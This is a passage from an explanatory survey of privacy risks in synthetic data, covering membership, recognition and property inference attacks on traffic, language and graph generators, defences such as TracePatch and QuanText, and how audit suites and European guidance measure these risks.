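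Recognising a source could also allow attribute inference, which goes beyond membership. If one artificial source closely resembled the nurse's laptop, an attacker might look at the other services that source contacted and assume that she used them too. The attack's success would depend on whether the generator had kept her behaviour together in one artificial source or spread it over many, which TraceBleed doesn't measure.

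### Altering the output with TracePatch

Jin and colleagues also propose a defence, TracePatch, which edits synthetic traffic after generation and so works with any generator. The data owner trains a copy of TraceBleed and uses it to find the synthetic chunks that most resemble real sources. An optimiser then searches for small changes to packet sizes and timing that would make those chunks harder to match to the sources.

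Unrestricted changes would distort the traffic, so a second program enforces rules chosen by the data owner. One rule might keep a flow's total duration roughly constant. If the optimiser delays one packet, the second program speeds up others to compensate.

On NetShare's backbone traffic, TracePatch lowered the attack's F1 below that of a coin toss and made fidelity 9% worse. In a separate test with RealTabFormer, anomaly detectors trained on the edited traffic performed about as well as those trained on the unedited traffic. However, in one of the five settings the unedited traffic was already a poor substitute for real traffic, and the detectors' results differed by 450% from those with real traffic.

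TracePatch offers no formal guarantee. It moves chunks away from real sources using the distance measure from one version of TraceBleed, so an attacker who used other features or trained on edited traffic might still recognise those sources. The low F1 isn't conclusive either, since an attack can score badly just by rarely predicting "in".

The defence also weakened as the synthetic dataset grew. With the same number of editing rounds, it lowered the attack's F1 by 12% when the synthetic dataset was as large as the original, but by only 0.6% when it was ten times as large. More rounds might help, although each took about 52 minutes for a million packets. A hospital that wanted to use TracePatch would have to decide how large the synthetic dataset will be, then test the edited traffic with attacks it had not been trained to defeat.

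## Inferring properties of a whole training set from language and graph models

TraceBleed requires a recording of the targeted user, but inferring a fact about the whole training set, such as the share of a hospital's patients who are women, requires no information about any patient. If the generator is faithful, about the same share of its artificial patients will be women, so the attacker can sample some of them and count the women. The earlier proofs showed that resistance to membership inference doesn't prevent this. Experiments on image, language and graph generators show how accurate the count is in practice and when it fails.

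### Sample, label and count

The simplest attack has three steps:

1. Draw $n$ samples from the generator.
2. Use a classifier or a language model to label each sample as having the property or not.
3. Report the share that has it.

If a share $r$ of the generator's output has the property, chance makes the count miss $r$ by an average of about

$$0.8\sqrt{\frac{r(1-r)}{n}}$$

With $r$ at 50% and 1,000 samples, this is 1.3 percentage points. Quadrupling the number of samples halves it. The size of the training set doesn't appear in the formula, so a hospital can't make the count less accurate by training on more patients.

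Drawing more samples does not remove two other sources of error. The generator may produce a different share from the one in its training data, and the classifier may mislabel samples. Suppose 70% of the artificial patients are women and the classifier labels 80% of each sex correctly. It will label 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62% as women. An attacker who has measured the classifier's error rates can reverse this calculation and recover the 70%.

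Zhou, Chen and colleagues carried out the first attacks of this kind on generative adversarial networks in *Property Inference Attacks Against GANs* (2021). For each of five tasks, they trained 40 networks on data in which between 30% and 70% of records had the property in question, then estimated that share by classifying 20,000 samples from each network. The average error was 2.4 percentage points for the share of men in celebrity photographs and 2.9 points for the share of high earners in census records. It was 9.7 points for the share of young people in a set of Asian faces, where the classifier was right only about 80% of the time. The age attack was therefore little better than always answering 50%, which would have been wrong by 12 points on average.

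The effect of sample size was at first close to what theory predicts. For networks trained on equal numbers of men and women, the average error fell from 17.8 points with four samples to 3.7 with 1,024. Chance alone gives an error of about 19 points with four samples but only 1.2 with 1,024, so most of the remaining error must come from the labels or the generator.

Wrong labels can ruin the attack even when the generator reproduces its training data well. In one test, 30% of the training faces were men, but an off-the-shelf gender classifier labeled 56% of those same photographs as men. It labeled 59% of the generated faces as men, so the attacker's estimate was wrong by 29 points.

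### The share of women in a medical chatbot's training data

Text is harder to label than a photograph, because a patient may reveal her sex only by mentioning her gynaecologist. Patterns a language model learned in its original training may also hide the effect of the hospital's data. In *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?*, Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2025) tested whether property inference works despite these problems. They fine-tuned (further trained) three language models on data from ChatDoctor, a collection of conversations in which a patient describes a problem and a doctor replies.

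For the main test, they built training sets of 6,500 conversations in which 30%, 50% or 70% of the patients were women, with three sets for each share. They fine-tuned each model in two modes. Question-answering mode trains the model to produce the doctor's reply from the patient's message, while chat-completion mode trains it to produce the whole conversation, including the patient's part.

In the first attack, the sampling estimator, the attacker gives the model an opening such as "Hi, doctor, I have a medical question" and lets it continue as the patient. Huang and colleagues used three openings with 2,000 samples each, and had GPT-4o label the patient's sex and discard unclear cases.

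The second attack uses shadow models and requires much more knowledge. The attacker must know which base model the hospital started from, how it fine-tuned the model and how many conversations it used. The attacker also needs similar conversations from elsewhere. The attack then runs as follows:

1. Build training sets with seven different shares of women, from 20% to 80%, and fine-tune five or six shadow models on each.
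2. Generate about 100,000 texts per opening from each shadow model, and record how often each word appears.
3. Pick the words whose frequency best tracks the share of women.
4. Train a prediction model to estimate the share from those frequencies, and apply it to the hospital's model.

The table shows the average error over the three shares, in percentage points. The perplexity attack also uses shadow models, but it compares how well each model predicts women's and men's conversations. The first row follows from the choice of shares, since an attacker who always answers 50% is wrong by 20, 0 and 20 points.

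| Attack | Llama-1, replies only | Pythia, replies only | Llama-3, replies only | Llama-1, whole conversation | Pythia, whole conversation | Llama-3, whole conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering 50% | 13.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| Asking the model for the share | 15.3 | – | 13.0 | 16.4 | – | 12.7 |
| Perplexity | 20.7 | 19.8 | 19.1 | 18.3 | 7.9 | 14.6 |
| Counting generated patients | 17.8 | 26.8 | 14.5 | 2.6 | 3.8 | 1.1 |
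| Word frequencies | 8.5 | 13.1 | 8.8 | 3.3 | 4.4 | 3.9 |

Counting works very well on models that learned the whole conversation. With Llama-3, 500 samples were enough to bring the error below two percentage points, about as low as random sampling allows at that sample size.

Counting did worse than always answering 50% on models trained only on the replies. Patients usually reveal their sex in their own messages, which these models were not trained to write. When prompted for a patient message, the models rely on their original training. Before fine-tuning, 63–68% of the patients they generated were women, and the attack's largest errors, of 24 to 47 percentage points, came when the true share of women was 30%.

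Word frequencies still helped in this case, although they barely beat always guessing 50% for Pythia. Some of the useful words were only indirectly linked to sex. In Llama-3's output, for example, "cigarette" became rarer as the share of women in the training data rose. The attack also depended on knowing the base model. When Huang and colleagues used Llama-3 shadow models to attack a Llama-1 model trained on replies, the error at true shares of 30% and 70% rose from about 7 percentage points to 20, the same as always guessing 50%.

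Huang and colleagues also tried to infer how common three kinds of diagnosis were in a set of 50,000 conversations. Both the patient and the doctor discuss a diagnosis, so counting worked in both modes. With Llama-3 fine-tuned on whole conversations, the estimates were off by 0.6 percentage points for mental disorders (true share 5.1%) and 1.8 points for digestive disorders (12.7%). Without fine-tuning, the same model was off by 3.5 and 4.6 points. The attacks did worse on childbirth, missing its true share of 10.6% by 4.6 to 8.0 points. They suspect that safety training had made the base models less likely to write about pregnancy.

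The diagnosis results are weaker evidence than the gender results because each diagnosis was tested at only one true share. Asking Llama-1 directly for the share of digestive disorders gave an answer within 0.2 points of the true value, closer than the estimate from counting. This was probably luck, since direct questions failed on gender. Testing several true shares would have shown whether it was.

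### Three attacks on the same graph generators

These experiments didn't include membership attacks, so they can't show whether the two kinds of leak occur together. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) compare the two in *Inference Attacks Against Graph Generative Diffusion Models*, attacking three generators on six datasets. A graph is a set of points (nodes) and the connections between them, and each training record here is a whole graph, such as a molecule, a protein or a small social network.

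The property attack generates 1,000 graphs and calculates their average degree (connections per node). The reconstruction attack relies on a generator producing several near copies of any graph it has memorised. It pairs each generated graph with its closest match, selects the closest 10% of pairs, and keeps only the connections that both graphs in a pair share. To test membership, the attacker feeds a candidate graph into the generator, collects 100 outputs and checks how much they resemble each other.

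The table shows averages of the published results, using the better of the two membership attacks. The degree error is a percentage of the true value, so a smaller error means a greater leak. The reconstruction F1 measures how accurately the attack recovered connections.

| Results averaged | Membership AUC | Degree error | Reconstruction F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDP-GNN, all datasets | 0.91 | 1.3% | 0.87 |
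| GDSS, all datasets | 0.94 | 6.3% | 0.87 |
| Digress, all datasets | 0.92 | 8.4% | 0.83 |
| IMDB-BINARY (social), all generators | 0.99 | 3.3% | 0.89 |
| IMDB-MULTI (social), all generators | 0.98 | 3.1% | 0.91 |
| Ego-small (citations), all generators | 0.98 | 4.9% | 0.83 |
| ENZYMES (proteins), all generators | 0.89 | 7.5% | 0.88 |
| MUTAG (molecules), all generators | 0.88 | 8.3% | 0.82 |
| QM9 (molecules), all generators | 0.84 | 5.1% | 0.81 |

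Across datasets, vulnerability to membership inference, reconstruction and property inference is weakly correlated. The two IMDB datasets are among the most exposed to all three attacks, and MUTAG is consistently among the least. QM9 is the hardest to attack with membership inference and reconstruction but ranks near the middle for property inference. With only six datasets, the correlation could easily be due to chance.

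Membership inference and property inference rank the generators differently. The attack inferred average degree most accurately from EDP-GNN, which had the lowest membership score, though the three membership scores are close. This makes sense if membership inference and reconstruction depend on how much a generator memorises, while property inference depends on how well its output matches the data overall. A hospital that ranked these generators by membership score alone would choose EDP-GNN, even though it reveals the average degree most accurately.

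None of the generators resisted membership inference, so these results don't show a release passing the membership test while leaking a property. The nearest case is EDP-GNN on MUTAG, with a membership AUC of 0.75 and a degree error of only 0.8%, but an attack with access to the model's gradients reached 0.83. The comparison is also imperfect because the researchers trained on half of each dataset for the membership test and on 70% for the other attacks.

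Wang and colleagues write in their introduction that the reconstruction attack recovered up to 36% of the training graphs exactly, but their detailed results show 22% recovered exactly and 36% recovered with an F1 above 0.75. The property results, like the distances between real and synthetic traffic, lack a baseline, because the paper doesn't report how close an outsider could have come by averaging other public molecules or social networks.

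The older image experiments come closer to separating property inference from membership inference. Zhou and colleagues ran an existing membership attack on networks trained on 2,048 celebrity photographs, and its AUC was 0.52, barely better than guessing. Their property attack had estimated the share of men to within a few percentage points, though on networks trained on 40,000 photographs. They then combined the two attacks. Because only 30% of the training faces were men, the attacker treated women as more likely to be members, and the AUC rose to 0.61. This can work only if the non-members had a different mix of men and women. The gain came from recognising the group, as it probably did in the traffic tests, and does not help identify which women were in the training set.

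### Why differential privacy leaves the totals visible

Differential privacy limits the effect of a single record, whereas *Formalizing Distribution Inference Risks* (2021) describes property inference attacks as targeting the distribution that all the records came from.

Turning the ChatDoctor training set with 30% women into the one with 50% means removing 1,300 men's conversations and adding 1,300 women's, for a total of 2,600 changes. By the group privacy rule, a guarantee of $\varepsilon$ per record weakens to $2600\varepsilon$ across these changes. At $\varepsilon = 1$, the resulting guarantee rules out nothing. To bring the total down to 1, the hospital would need an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.0004 per record. The standard method of releasing a single count with that guarantee adds noise with a standard deviation of about 3,700, more than half the size of the dataset.

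Differential privacy also protects aggregate statistics only weakly by design. *Formalizing and Estimating Distribution Inference Risks* (2021) points out that most differentially private methods aim to make these statistics as accurate as the guarantee for individuals allows. Hiding a statistic such as the share of women would defeat that purpose.

In *QuanText*, Wang, Lin and Fanti (2026) tested this on synthetic tweets and medical conversations produced with two differentially private methods, one of which adds noise while fine-tuning a language model. With $\varepsilon$ between 1 and 4, an attacker could still estimate the confidential shares closely by labelling and counting the synthetic texts, and a stricter $\varepsilon$ made little difference. The researchers explain that the noise averages zero, so it mostly cancels out when the attacker combines many records.

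### Changing the share on purpose

If the hospital wants to hide the share of women, it has to change that share in what it releases. It could discard records before training until the share matches a public figure, or change the model afterwards. Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks*, trained a finished chatbot further, rewarding it for inventing patients that moved the share of women towards 50%.

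On a Llama-1 model trained on whole conversations, this defence raised the counting attack's error from 3.5 points to between 14 and 17, depending on the training method. That is no better than always answering 50%. The word-frequency attack was harder to stop, with an error of only 7 to 8 points. The counting attack also recovered some accuracy, with errors of 8 to 12 points, when it used openings that weren't used in the defence's training.

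Discarding records worked better on this dataset, raising both errors to more than 13 points. Huang and colleagues prefer the training approach because discarding records makes the model less useful, and on a second dataset of medical calculations, discarding did lower accuracy from 37% to 35%. Neither defence lowered the quality score on the conversations, but this measure probably couldn't have detected any harm, because the base model scored just as well without ChatDoctor training.

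QuanText, the method that Wang, Lin and Fanti propose, protects text released directly. Suppose the hospital wants to publish 600 conversations, 32% of them from women, without revealing that figure. It would:

1. List some possible shares, such as 5%, 15%, 25% and so on up to 95%.
2. Find the five closest to the real share, which are 15%, 25%, 35%, 45% and 55%.
3. Pick one of the five at random, say 55%.
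4. Have a language model rewrite about 138 of the men's conversations as women's, reusing relevant phrases from the originals.

An outsider who counts 55% women and knows exactly how the method works learns only that the real share is above 30%, because 55% is among the five closest options for any higher share. With several attributes, QuanText makes a separate random choice for each part of their joint distribution. Otherwise, an attacker could infer a hidden share from related attributes, as happened with "cigarette" in the word-frequency attack.

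The method comes with a guarantee. If the attacker could guess the exact share with probability $\alpha$ before the release, then afterwards

$$\text{success} \le \alpha \times l \times \left(\frac{\gamma}{k}\right)^{c}$$

where $\gamma$ is the number of options on each list, $k$ is the number of close ones to choose from, and $c$ is the number of random choices. The factor $l$ measures how much a text's style reveals about its content, and equals 1 if style reveals nothing. In the hospital example, $\gamma/k$ is 10/5 and $c$ is 1, so the release at most doubles the attacker's chance when $l = 1$.

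The guarantee weakens quickly with more attributes. For 3,000 tweets labelled by topic, stance and sentiment, QuanText makes one choice for the topics, then one for stance and one for sentiment within each of five topics, for a total of 11. An attacker who has no idea how many tweets are about abortion has a 1/3,001 chance of guessing the exact number. Even at the strictest setting tested, where $\gamma/k = 2$, the bound allows a success rate of up to 68%. With $\gamma/k = 4$, the bound exceeds 100%, so it guarantees no protection. The guarantee also assumes that the language model rewrites every text as instructed, and the researchers say that $l$ is hard to estimate.

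They therefore rely mainly on experiments. For the share of tweets about abortion, tightening $\gamma/k$ from 12 to 2 raised the counting attack's error from about 1 percentage point to 10, and an overall usefulness score fell from 0.85 to 0.77. When $\gamma/k$ was 8 or below, QuanText beat the differentially private methods on both measures. The experiments lack a baseline for an attacker who hasn't seen the release. With five topics, such an attacker might guess 20% for each and already be within ten points of the truth.

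The usefulness score may also understate how much usefulness is lost, because it averages four measures of how closely the released texts as a whole resemble the originals. A researcher studying how men and women describe chest pain would be using conversations in which the method had changed patients' sex. The method's guarantee also covers the confidential share but not individual patients, the opposite of differential privacy. It reuses phrases from each original, so a patient's distinctive wording could survive in the published version.

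*Protecting Global Properties of Datasets with Distribution Privacy Mechanisms* (2022) proposes a more formal defense that adds noise to hide chosen properties of a dataset. Its methods made a property inference attack less successful and kept the data much more useful than ordinary differential privacy did when extended to cover a large group of records.

### Whether a dataset's properties need protection

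Domingo-Ferrer argues that property inference isn't a significant privacy risk, because it reveals a general fact about the training data and nothing specific about any person in it. Examples in the literature include inferring whether a classifier's training data contained Google traffic and whether a network had learned mainly from images of white men. Disclosing such facts may embarrass the developer, but it doesn't reveal a particular person's diagnosis. Domingo-Ferrer sees these attacks as more useful for checking whether a developer's data are biased.

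There is also a practical objection to preventing these inferences. Ganev and De Cristofaro note that good synthetic data are supposed to preserve the statistical patterns of the original, so blocking the inferences would defeat the purpose. Huang and colleagues accept that nobody can hide every property and still have a useful model, but they reply that owners usually want to hide only a few properties, often ones unrelated to the model's task. For example, a customer-service chatbot doesn't need to reveal that most of a company's customers have low incomes.

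That example shows the limit of Domingo-Ferrer's argument. The argument is a good reason not to treat every trained model as personal data, which is the regulatory question the paper addresses. But it doesn't address the risk to a company whose competitors would pay to know who its customers are, or to a biotechnology firm whose molecules reveal its line of research. A hospital may also want to hide how many of its patients have HIV, because the figure could stigmatise everyone who goes there. Huang and colleagues call this confidentiality and distinguish it from individual privacy, so the two sides disagree more about which harms count than about the facts.

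The distinction is harder to maintain when the group is small. Suppose a village clinic trains a generator on its 12 patients, three of whom have been treated for alcohol dependence, and trains it again after a thirteenth joins. If the share of treated patients rises from 25% to 31%, the new patient has been treated too. With 5,000 samples from each generator, the sampling error in each estimate would be only about half a point, although errors in the generators, like those of one to four points in the chatbot tests, could hide the change. Differential privacy for each patient would help here, because the answer depends on one person's record.

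Domingo-Ferrer accepts one exception, in federated learning, where many devices train a shared model without pooling their data. If a phone trains on its owner's health measurements, a property of that training set is a fact about the owner. For example, the share of 500 heart readings that show an irregular rhythm is close to a diagnosis. Differential privacy for each reading would do little to hide that share, for the same reason that protecting each flow did little to protect the nurse, so the guarantee has to treat all 500 readings as one unit.

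## What evaluation suites for released synthetic data should test

The hospital's generators could reveal a patient's presence in the training data, a value in her record, a nurse's habits, the addresses of real machines, or the share of patients with HIV. None of the test suites compared below covers all five. Many companies measure only how far the synthetic records are from the real ones, and the stronger suites focus on membership inference.

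### What distance metrics measure and miss

Three distance metrics are common. Distance to the closest record (DCR) is the distance from a synthetic record to the nearest training record. The nearest neighbour distance ratio divides that distance by the distance to the second-nearest training record, so it is low when a synthetic record is close to one isolated training record. The identical match share counts exact copies. Auditors turn each metric into a pass/fail test by comparing the synthetic records with real records held back from training. For DCR, they usually compare the 5th percentiles, and the release passes if the synthetic records are no closer to the training data than the held-back records are.

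Ganev and De Cristofaro (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Similarity-based Privacy Metrics*, reviewed twelve vendors of synthetic data. All of them used a distance metric or a similar filter, almost all advertised compliance with privacy law, and six offered no differential privacy.

A privacy test based on a percentile can miss the people most at risk. In an example by Ganev and De Cristofaro, a synthetic file contains near copies of three outliers from the training data, plus 70 copies of one harmless point. The near copies make up 4.1% of the file, so they fall below the 5th percentile and the file passes.

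In Yao and colleagues' tests of older generators, the most exposed record belonged to the only person in a census extract whose native country was "Holland-Netherlands". The generator CTGAN produced that value in 92% of its synthetic datasets when trained on this record, and never without it. Anyone who searched for the value could usually tell whether this person was in the training data. Every dataset still passed the distance to closest record (DCR) test, because DCR gives all 15 columns equal weight and one rare value barely changes the distance.

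The DCR test also failed to detect leakage from newer generators. All 20 datasets that Yao and colleagues generated with two diffusion models passed it. Yet for each of the ten datasets from one model, an attacker with the model's weights identified more than 20% of the training records tested, with no false alarms among 200 non-members. Changing the percentile didn't help for one combination of generator and data, where every dataset passed at every cut-off up to the 10th percentile.

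The metrics do detect wholesale copying. In *Empirical Evaluation of Structured Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics*, Plasencia Palacios, Boudewijn and colleagues (2026), several of whom work for the vendor Aindo, mixed training records into test files. As the leaked share of the training set rose from zero to 100%, the DCR score rose from about 0 to its maximum of 1. But the smallest leak they inserted was a fifth of the training set, so the experiment doesn't show whether DCR would detect a leak of one person's data. Counting exact copies was a weaker test. When they made a generator overfit Texas hospital data, only 1.6% of the records it produced were exact copies, although the DCR score was 0.48.

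The scores can also leak private information. Suppose a vendor's software shows customers the exact number of matches between any file and the real data. An attacker adds a guessed patient record to a synthetic file and asks for the score again. If the number of matches rises, the patient is in the training table. The attacker can also learn the patient's diagnosis by trying each possible one.

ReconSyn, an attack by Ganev and De Cristofaro, extends this idea to whole records. It samples the generator and uses the scores to find real records in the output, then alters those records to search for more. Across five generators and five datasets, it recovered 78–100% of the outliers with no false positives, using only synthetic datasets that had passed the metrics' tests. Training with differential privacy didn't stop it, because the vendor calculates the scores directly from the real data.

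Most of that leak came from the scores, so an ordinary synthetic file doesn't necessarily expose 78% of its outliers. A hospital that publishes one file and keeps the scores private isn't open to this attack, but it should treat publishing detailed audit results as another release of the data.

### Suites that run attacks

Anonymeter, which Giomi and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs only the synthetic file and some real records. Plasencia Palacios and colleagues describe its three attacks:

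1. For singling out, it finds a combination of values that is unique in the synthetic data and guesses that exactly one real person has it.
2. For linkability, it splits a real record into two sets of columns, such as a patient's address details and her medical details. It succeeds if the same synthetic record is among the nearest to both halves.
3. For inference, it finds the synthetic record most similar to a patient's known values and copies the hidden value from it.

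Anonymeter then repeats the attacks on people outside the training set and uses their results as the baseline in the advantage formula.

This is a sensible baseline, but the attacks are simple. Plasencia Palacios and colleagues ran the linkability test on a "synthetic" file made up entirely of training records from the census extract, and the score was only 0.64 out of 1. Many people probably shared the same half-record, which would make the right match hard to find.

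TAPAS tests a single chosen record much more thoroughly. Like the attack by Stadler and colleagues, it uses shadow models trained with and without the record, but its classifier uses the number of synthetic records that match the target on random subsets of columns. Yao and colleagues used an extended version with 1,000 shadow models per record and another 1,000 to test the attack. The auditor must know the generator's design and training settings.

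Synth-MIA, by Ward and colleagues, assumes an attacker who has only the released synthetic dataset and perhaps some reference data. It offers 13 attacks and reports the most successful. Most took a few seconds or less per dataset, and the slowest averaged 27 seconds. In their benchmark, the correlation between the best attack's AUC and a distance-to-closest-record (DCR) score was only 0.225.

Reporting the best attack's score can exaggerate leakage, because the best of many useless attacks will look better than guessing. Ward and colleagues trained on 80% of each table and divided the rest equally between non-members and reference data. A table of 1,000 rows therefore supplies 100 non-members, and a useless attack's AUC would typically differ from 0.5 by about 0.03. The highest AUC among ten independent useless attacks would average about 0.55. In the benchmark, the average best AUC for each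 of the nine generators was between 0.54 and 0.59, so part of the apparent leakage may be chance. Chance may also help explain why smaller tables seemed to leak more. An auditor can avoid the problem by choosing the best attack on half of the test records and reporting its score on the other half.

Scassola, Coser and Saccani (2026), in *ReMIA*, propose a cheaper test. Applied to the hospital's table, it would:

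1. split the patients at random into two halves;
2. train one generator on each half and draw a synthetic file from each;
3. train a classifier until it can tell the two synthetic files apart almost perfectly;
4. have the classifier guess which half each real patient came from.

If the generators learned only general patterns, the guesses should be right about half the time. The method needs two training runs, while the shadow-model attack in the same study needed 1,200.

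ReMIA detected a risk in 24 of 33 combinations of dataset and generator, compared with three of 33 for DCR. A shadow-model attack detected a risk in nine of 21 combinations when it targeted a typical record and in 19 of 21 when it targeted the most unusual record. ReMIA's scores had a correlation of only 0.17 with those of the attack on the most unusual record. For one generator with a very weak privacy setting, ReMIA's AUC was 0.61, while that attack's was 0.80. So ReMIA is useful for comparing how much generators leak overall, but a low score doesn't show that patients with unusual records are safe. ReMIA's authors work for Aindo, and one of the tested generators is Aindo's own.

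| Suite | What it mainly measures | Generators to train | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance metrics | Closeness to training records | 1 | Leaks involving a few people or columns |
| Anonymeter | Singling out, linkability and inference | 1 | Leaks that need more than simple matching |
| TAPAS | Membership of one chosen record | 1,000 or more per record | Exposed people whom nobody chose to test |
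| Synth-MIA | Membership, by the best of 13 attacks | 1 | Leaks that require knowledge of the generator |
| ReMIA | Which of two training sets a record came from | 2 | Exceptional individuals |

### The three risks in European guidance

EU and UK data protection law doesn't apply to anonymous data, so vendors have an incentive to call synthetic data anonymous. In 2014 the Article 29 Working Party, a group of European data protection authorities, named three risks that anonymisation must prevent. Singling out means isolating one person's record. Linkability means connecting two records about the same person or group. Inference means deducing, with significant probability, the value of one attribute from the values of others.

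Ganev and De Cristofaro match each risk to an attack that researchers can run. The last column shows how Anonymeter tests for the same risk.

| Risk | Attack in Ganev and De Cristofaro's mapping | Anonymeter's test |
|---|---|---|
| Singling out | Differencing: check whether the generator behaves differently with and without one record | Guess a combination of values that only one real person has |
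| Linkability | Membership inference | Match two halves of a person's record |
| Inference | Attribute inference | Copy the hidden value from the most similar synthetic record |

They add reconstruction as a threat to all three. They also acknowledge that a generator might resist differencing and still produce a rare combination of values that identifies someone, and that membership inference doesn't cover every way of linking synthetic records to an outside database.

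Researchers haven't agreed on which attacks test for singling out and which test for linkability. Plasencia Palacios and colleagues place membership inference under singling out instead of linkability. A vendor that says its data passed a linkability test could therefore mean very different attacks, so it should name the one it ran.

Regulators haven't set a numerical standard either. Ganev and De Cristofaro quote the UK's Information Commissioner's Office, which requires the risk of identification to be "sufficiently remote". The office tests this against a hypothetical "motivated intruder" who is competent and has access to appropriate resources. The European Data Protection Board advises assessors of AI models to consider direct access to the model and to use current attacks. A report published by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority warns that distance metrics alone don't address every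 privacy concern. *Toward practical anonymity* (2025), a white paper on synthetic data, notes that no universal standard defines when such data is anonymous.

All three risks concern people, so the mapping doesn't cover confidential properties of a dataset. A synthetic file might meet the legal standard and still reveal the hospital's complication rate, its network map or the model of its infusion pumps. Such leaks may matter to the hospital even though they don't identify a patient.

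Recognising a user is a less clear case. An attacker who matches a nurse's real traffic to her synthetic traffic has linked two sets of records about the same person, which fits the Working Party's definition of linkability. But the membership attacks in Ganev and De Cristofaro's mapping target single records, so they can miss her unless the auditor treats all her traffic as one unit.

A similar argument about baselines arises in law. Plasencia Palacios and colleagues explain that data can relate to a person through its content, purpose or result. If an insurer uses patterns from synthetic health data to raise a man's premium, the data arguably relates to him through its result, even if his record was never in the training set. But they warn that treating every general pattern this way would stretch the law too far.

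### What an expert panel agreed

Pilgram, Dankar and colleagues, in *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025), asked 13 privacy researchers to rate 11 recommendations over three anonymous rounds. The panel agreed on ten. It advised against using distance metrics alone, and the published version states that these metrics "lack precise interpretation and should be avoided". The panel considered only tabular data, so its advice doesn't cover recognisable users or network addresses.

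For attribute inference, the panel wanted results compared with those for people outside the training set. It would count a leak as unacceptable only if both the increase in accuracy and the final accuracy exceeded their limits. For example, a release that raises the chance of guessing a rare diagnosis from 1% to 3% triples it, but the guess is still almost always wrong. The panel was undecided about the only numerical threshold it considered, a limit of 0.2 on a rescaled F1 score for membership inference.

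The panel also recommended testing every record instead of a preselected "vulnerable" group. Haney, Pujol and Desfontaines found in *The search for better empirical privacy metrics* that attacks succeed much more often when auditors choose the most exposed targets. Auditors can do both by running attacks that need little compute on every record, then more compute-intensive ones on the records that look most exposed. Unusualness alone isn't enough to identify those records. When Yao and colleagues attacked every record in the census table described earlier, at least half of the 200 exposed records were outside the 100 that a standard score ranked as most vulnerable.

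Pilgram and colleagues also question the common assumption that an attacker who knows every column is the worst case. They tried all 1,048,575 combinations of 20 columns on ten health datasets and called a person a member if any synthetic record matched on the chosen columns. The best F1 fell sharply when the attacker used all 20 columns, because exact matches on so many values are rare.

The F1 score may explain part of this result. As in the TraceBleed tests, an attacker can raise it by calling everyone a member, which would give about 0.33 here. The panel recommends comparing F1 with the score from guessing. Testing several combinations of columns is still sensible, because real attackers will know different things.

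### A suite, line by line

A data owner should settle the first three lines below before running any tests.

1. **The secret and its owner.** List what outsiders must not learn and whom it would harm. This determines whom the attacker would test. Pilgram and colleagues simulated a training table of 1,000 young people with HIV in Ottawa, drawn from 2,172. An attacker who tests only people from that group already knows their diagnosis, and 46% of them are in the table. An attacker who wants to learn the diagnosis must test all 322,835 young people in the city, of whom 0.3% are in it. The same attack will be far less precise.
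2. **The attacker's access.** Record whether recipients get one file, unlimited samples or the model's weights, and what else they might know. Test with the greatest access that any recipient will have.
3. **The unit of privacy.** If one person contributes many records, protect and test them together.
4. **Membership.** Run a range of file-based attacks on every record, then shadow-model attacks on those with the highest scores and on some with rare values. Report how many members the attack finds at a low false positive rate.
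5. **Attributes.** Predict each sensitive column from the release, and compare the results for training members with those for similar people left out. Also compare them with what outsiders could predict without the release, because the publisher is responsible for general patterns too.
6. **Recognition.** First check whether the attack can recognise a person or device in raw data from another day. If it can't, its failure on synthetic data is no reassurance. Then leave a random half of the sources out of training, and compare how often the attack finds sources from each half.
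7. **Identifiers and properties.** Count the real addresses, names and other identifiers in the output, and estimate the confidential figures from line 1. Compare the release with fresh data from the same network to detect copying, and with public data or other networks to see what an outsider would learn.
8. **Volume.** Test as much data as recipients will get. Ward and colleagues found only a small increase in leakage when they tripled the size of the synthetic dataset, but the attack on a secret column described earlier needed far larger samples to reach its full strength. If recipients can query the generator, keep increasing the sample until the scores stop rising.
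9. **Uncertainty.** Give an interval with every result, and repeat the training with different random settings. Zero false alarms among 200 non-members is consistent with a true rate of up to about 1.5%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, the auditor needs about 3,000 non-members and no false alarms.

Training runs take up most of the computing time. If one run takes an hour, a single shadow-model attack with 1,200 runs takes 50 days on one machine. Haney and colleagues describe a faster method that uses fake records called canaries. The auditor adds a random half of them to the training data, trains one generator and tries to work out which half it was trained on. This tests many records in a single run, but they note that a one-run test can't reveal some attacks that work in the traditional setting.

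| Test | Approximate cost | When to leave it out |
|---|---|---|
| Membership, all records | One training run and a few minutes of attacks | The records don't describe people or anything else whose presence is secret |
| Membership, most exposed records | About 1,000 runs per record, or one run with canaries | A strict formal guarantee already covers the right unit |
| Attributes | One run, plus a prediction model for each sensitive column | No column is sensitive |
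| Recognition | One run, plus an attack model and recordings from another time | Each person contributes one record and nobody can connect it to others |
| Identifiers | Minutes, plus some fresh data | The owner removed every identifier before training and checked that none remains |
| Properties | Minutes to hours, depending on how hard the output is to label | The owner has published the figures or doesn't mind revealing them |

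For a small survey with one row per person, an auditor could skip the recognition tests and perhaps the property tests. For network traffic, tests for recognition and identifiers matter more than tests for predicting a single column. If only a few trusted researchers will receive the data under contract, the owner might accept canaries instead of shadow models.

### An internet provider's release

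Suppose an internet provider wants to give a university synthetic traffic for congestion research. It has a week of traffic from 4,000 households, trains a generator on a random 2,000 and holds back the rest. The release will be one file of 10 million flows, grouped by artificial household, with every address replaced. The provider is worried about an attacker who has an older recording of a household's traffic and wants to find that household in the file.

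Before testing, the provider limits how far the share of training items an attack flags may exceed the share of held-back items it flags. The difference, including the margin of error, must be less than one percentage point.

The best membership attack on single flows flags 0.13% of 100,000 training flows and 0.10% of 100,000 held-back flows, a gap of 0.03 percentage points, so the release passes easily.

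The provider then tests whether an attack can recognize training households from recordings made a month earlier. In the raw traffic, the attack finds 1,200 of the 2,000 training households and wrongly flags 20 of the others, so it is strong enough to be informative. In the synthetic traffic, it finds 180 and again wrongly flags 20. The gap between the true and false positive rates is 8 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 1.3, so the release fails.

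The provider also considers its rival's share of streaming traffic confidential. An outsider could estimate it at 31% from the synthetic data, and the true figure is 30%. But a public market report already gives an equally close estimate of 29%, so the outsider gains nothing and the provider doesn't count this as a leak.

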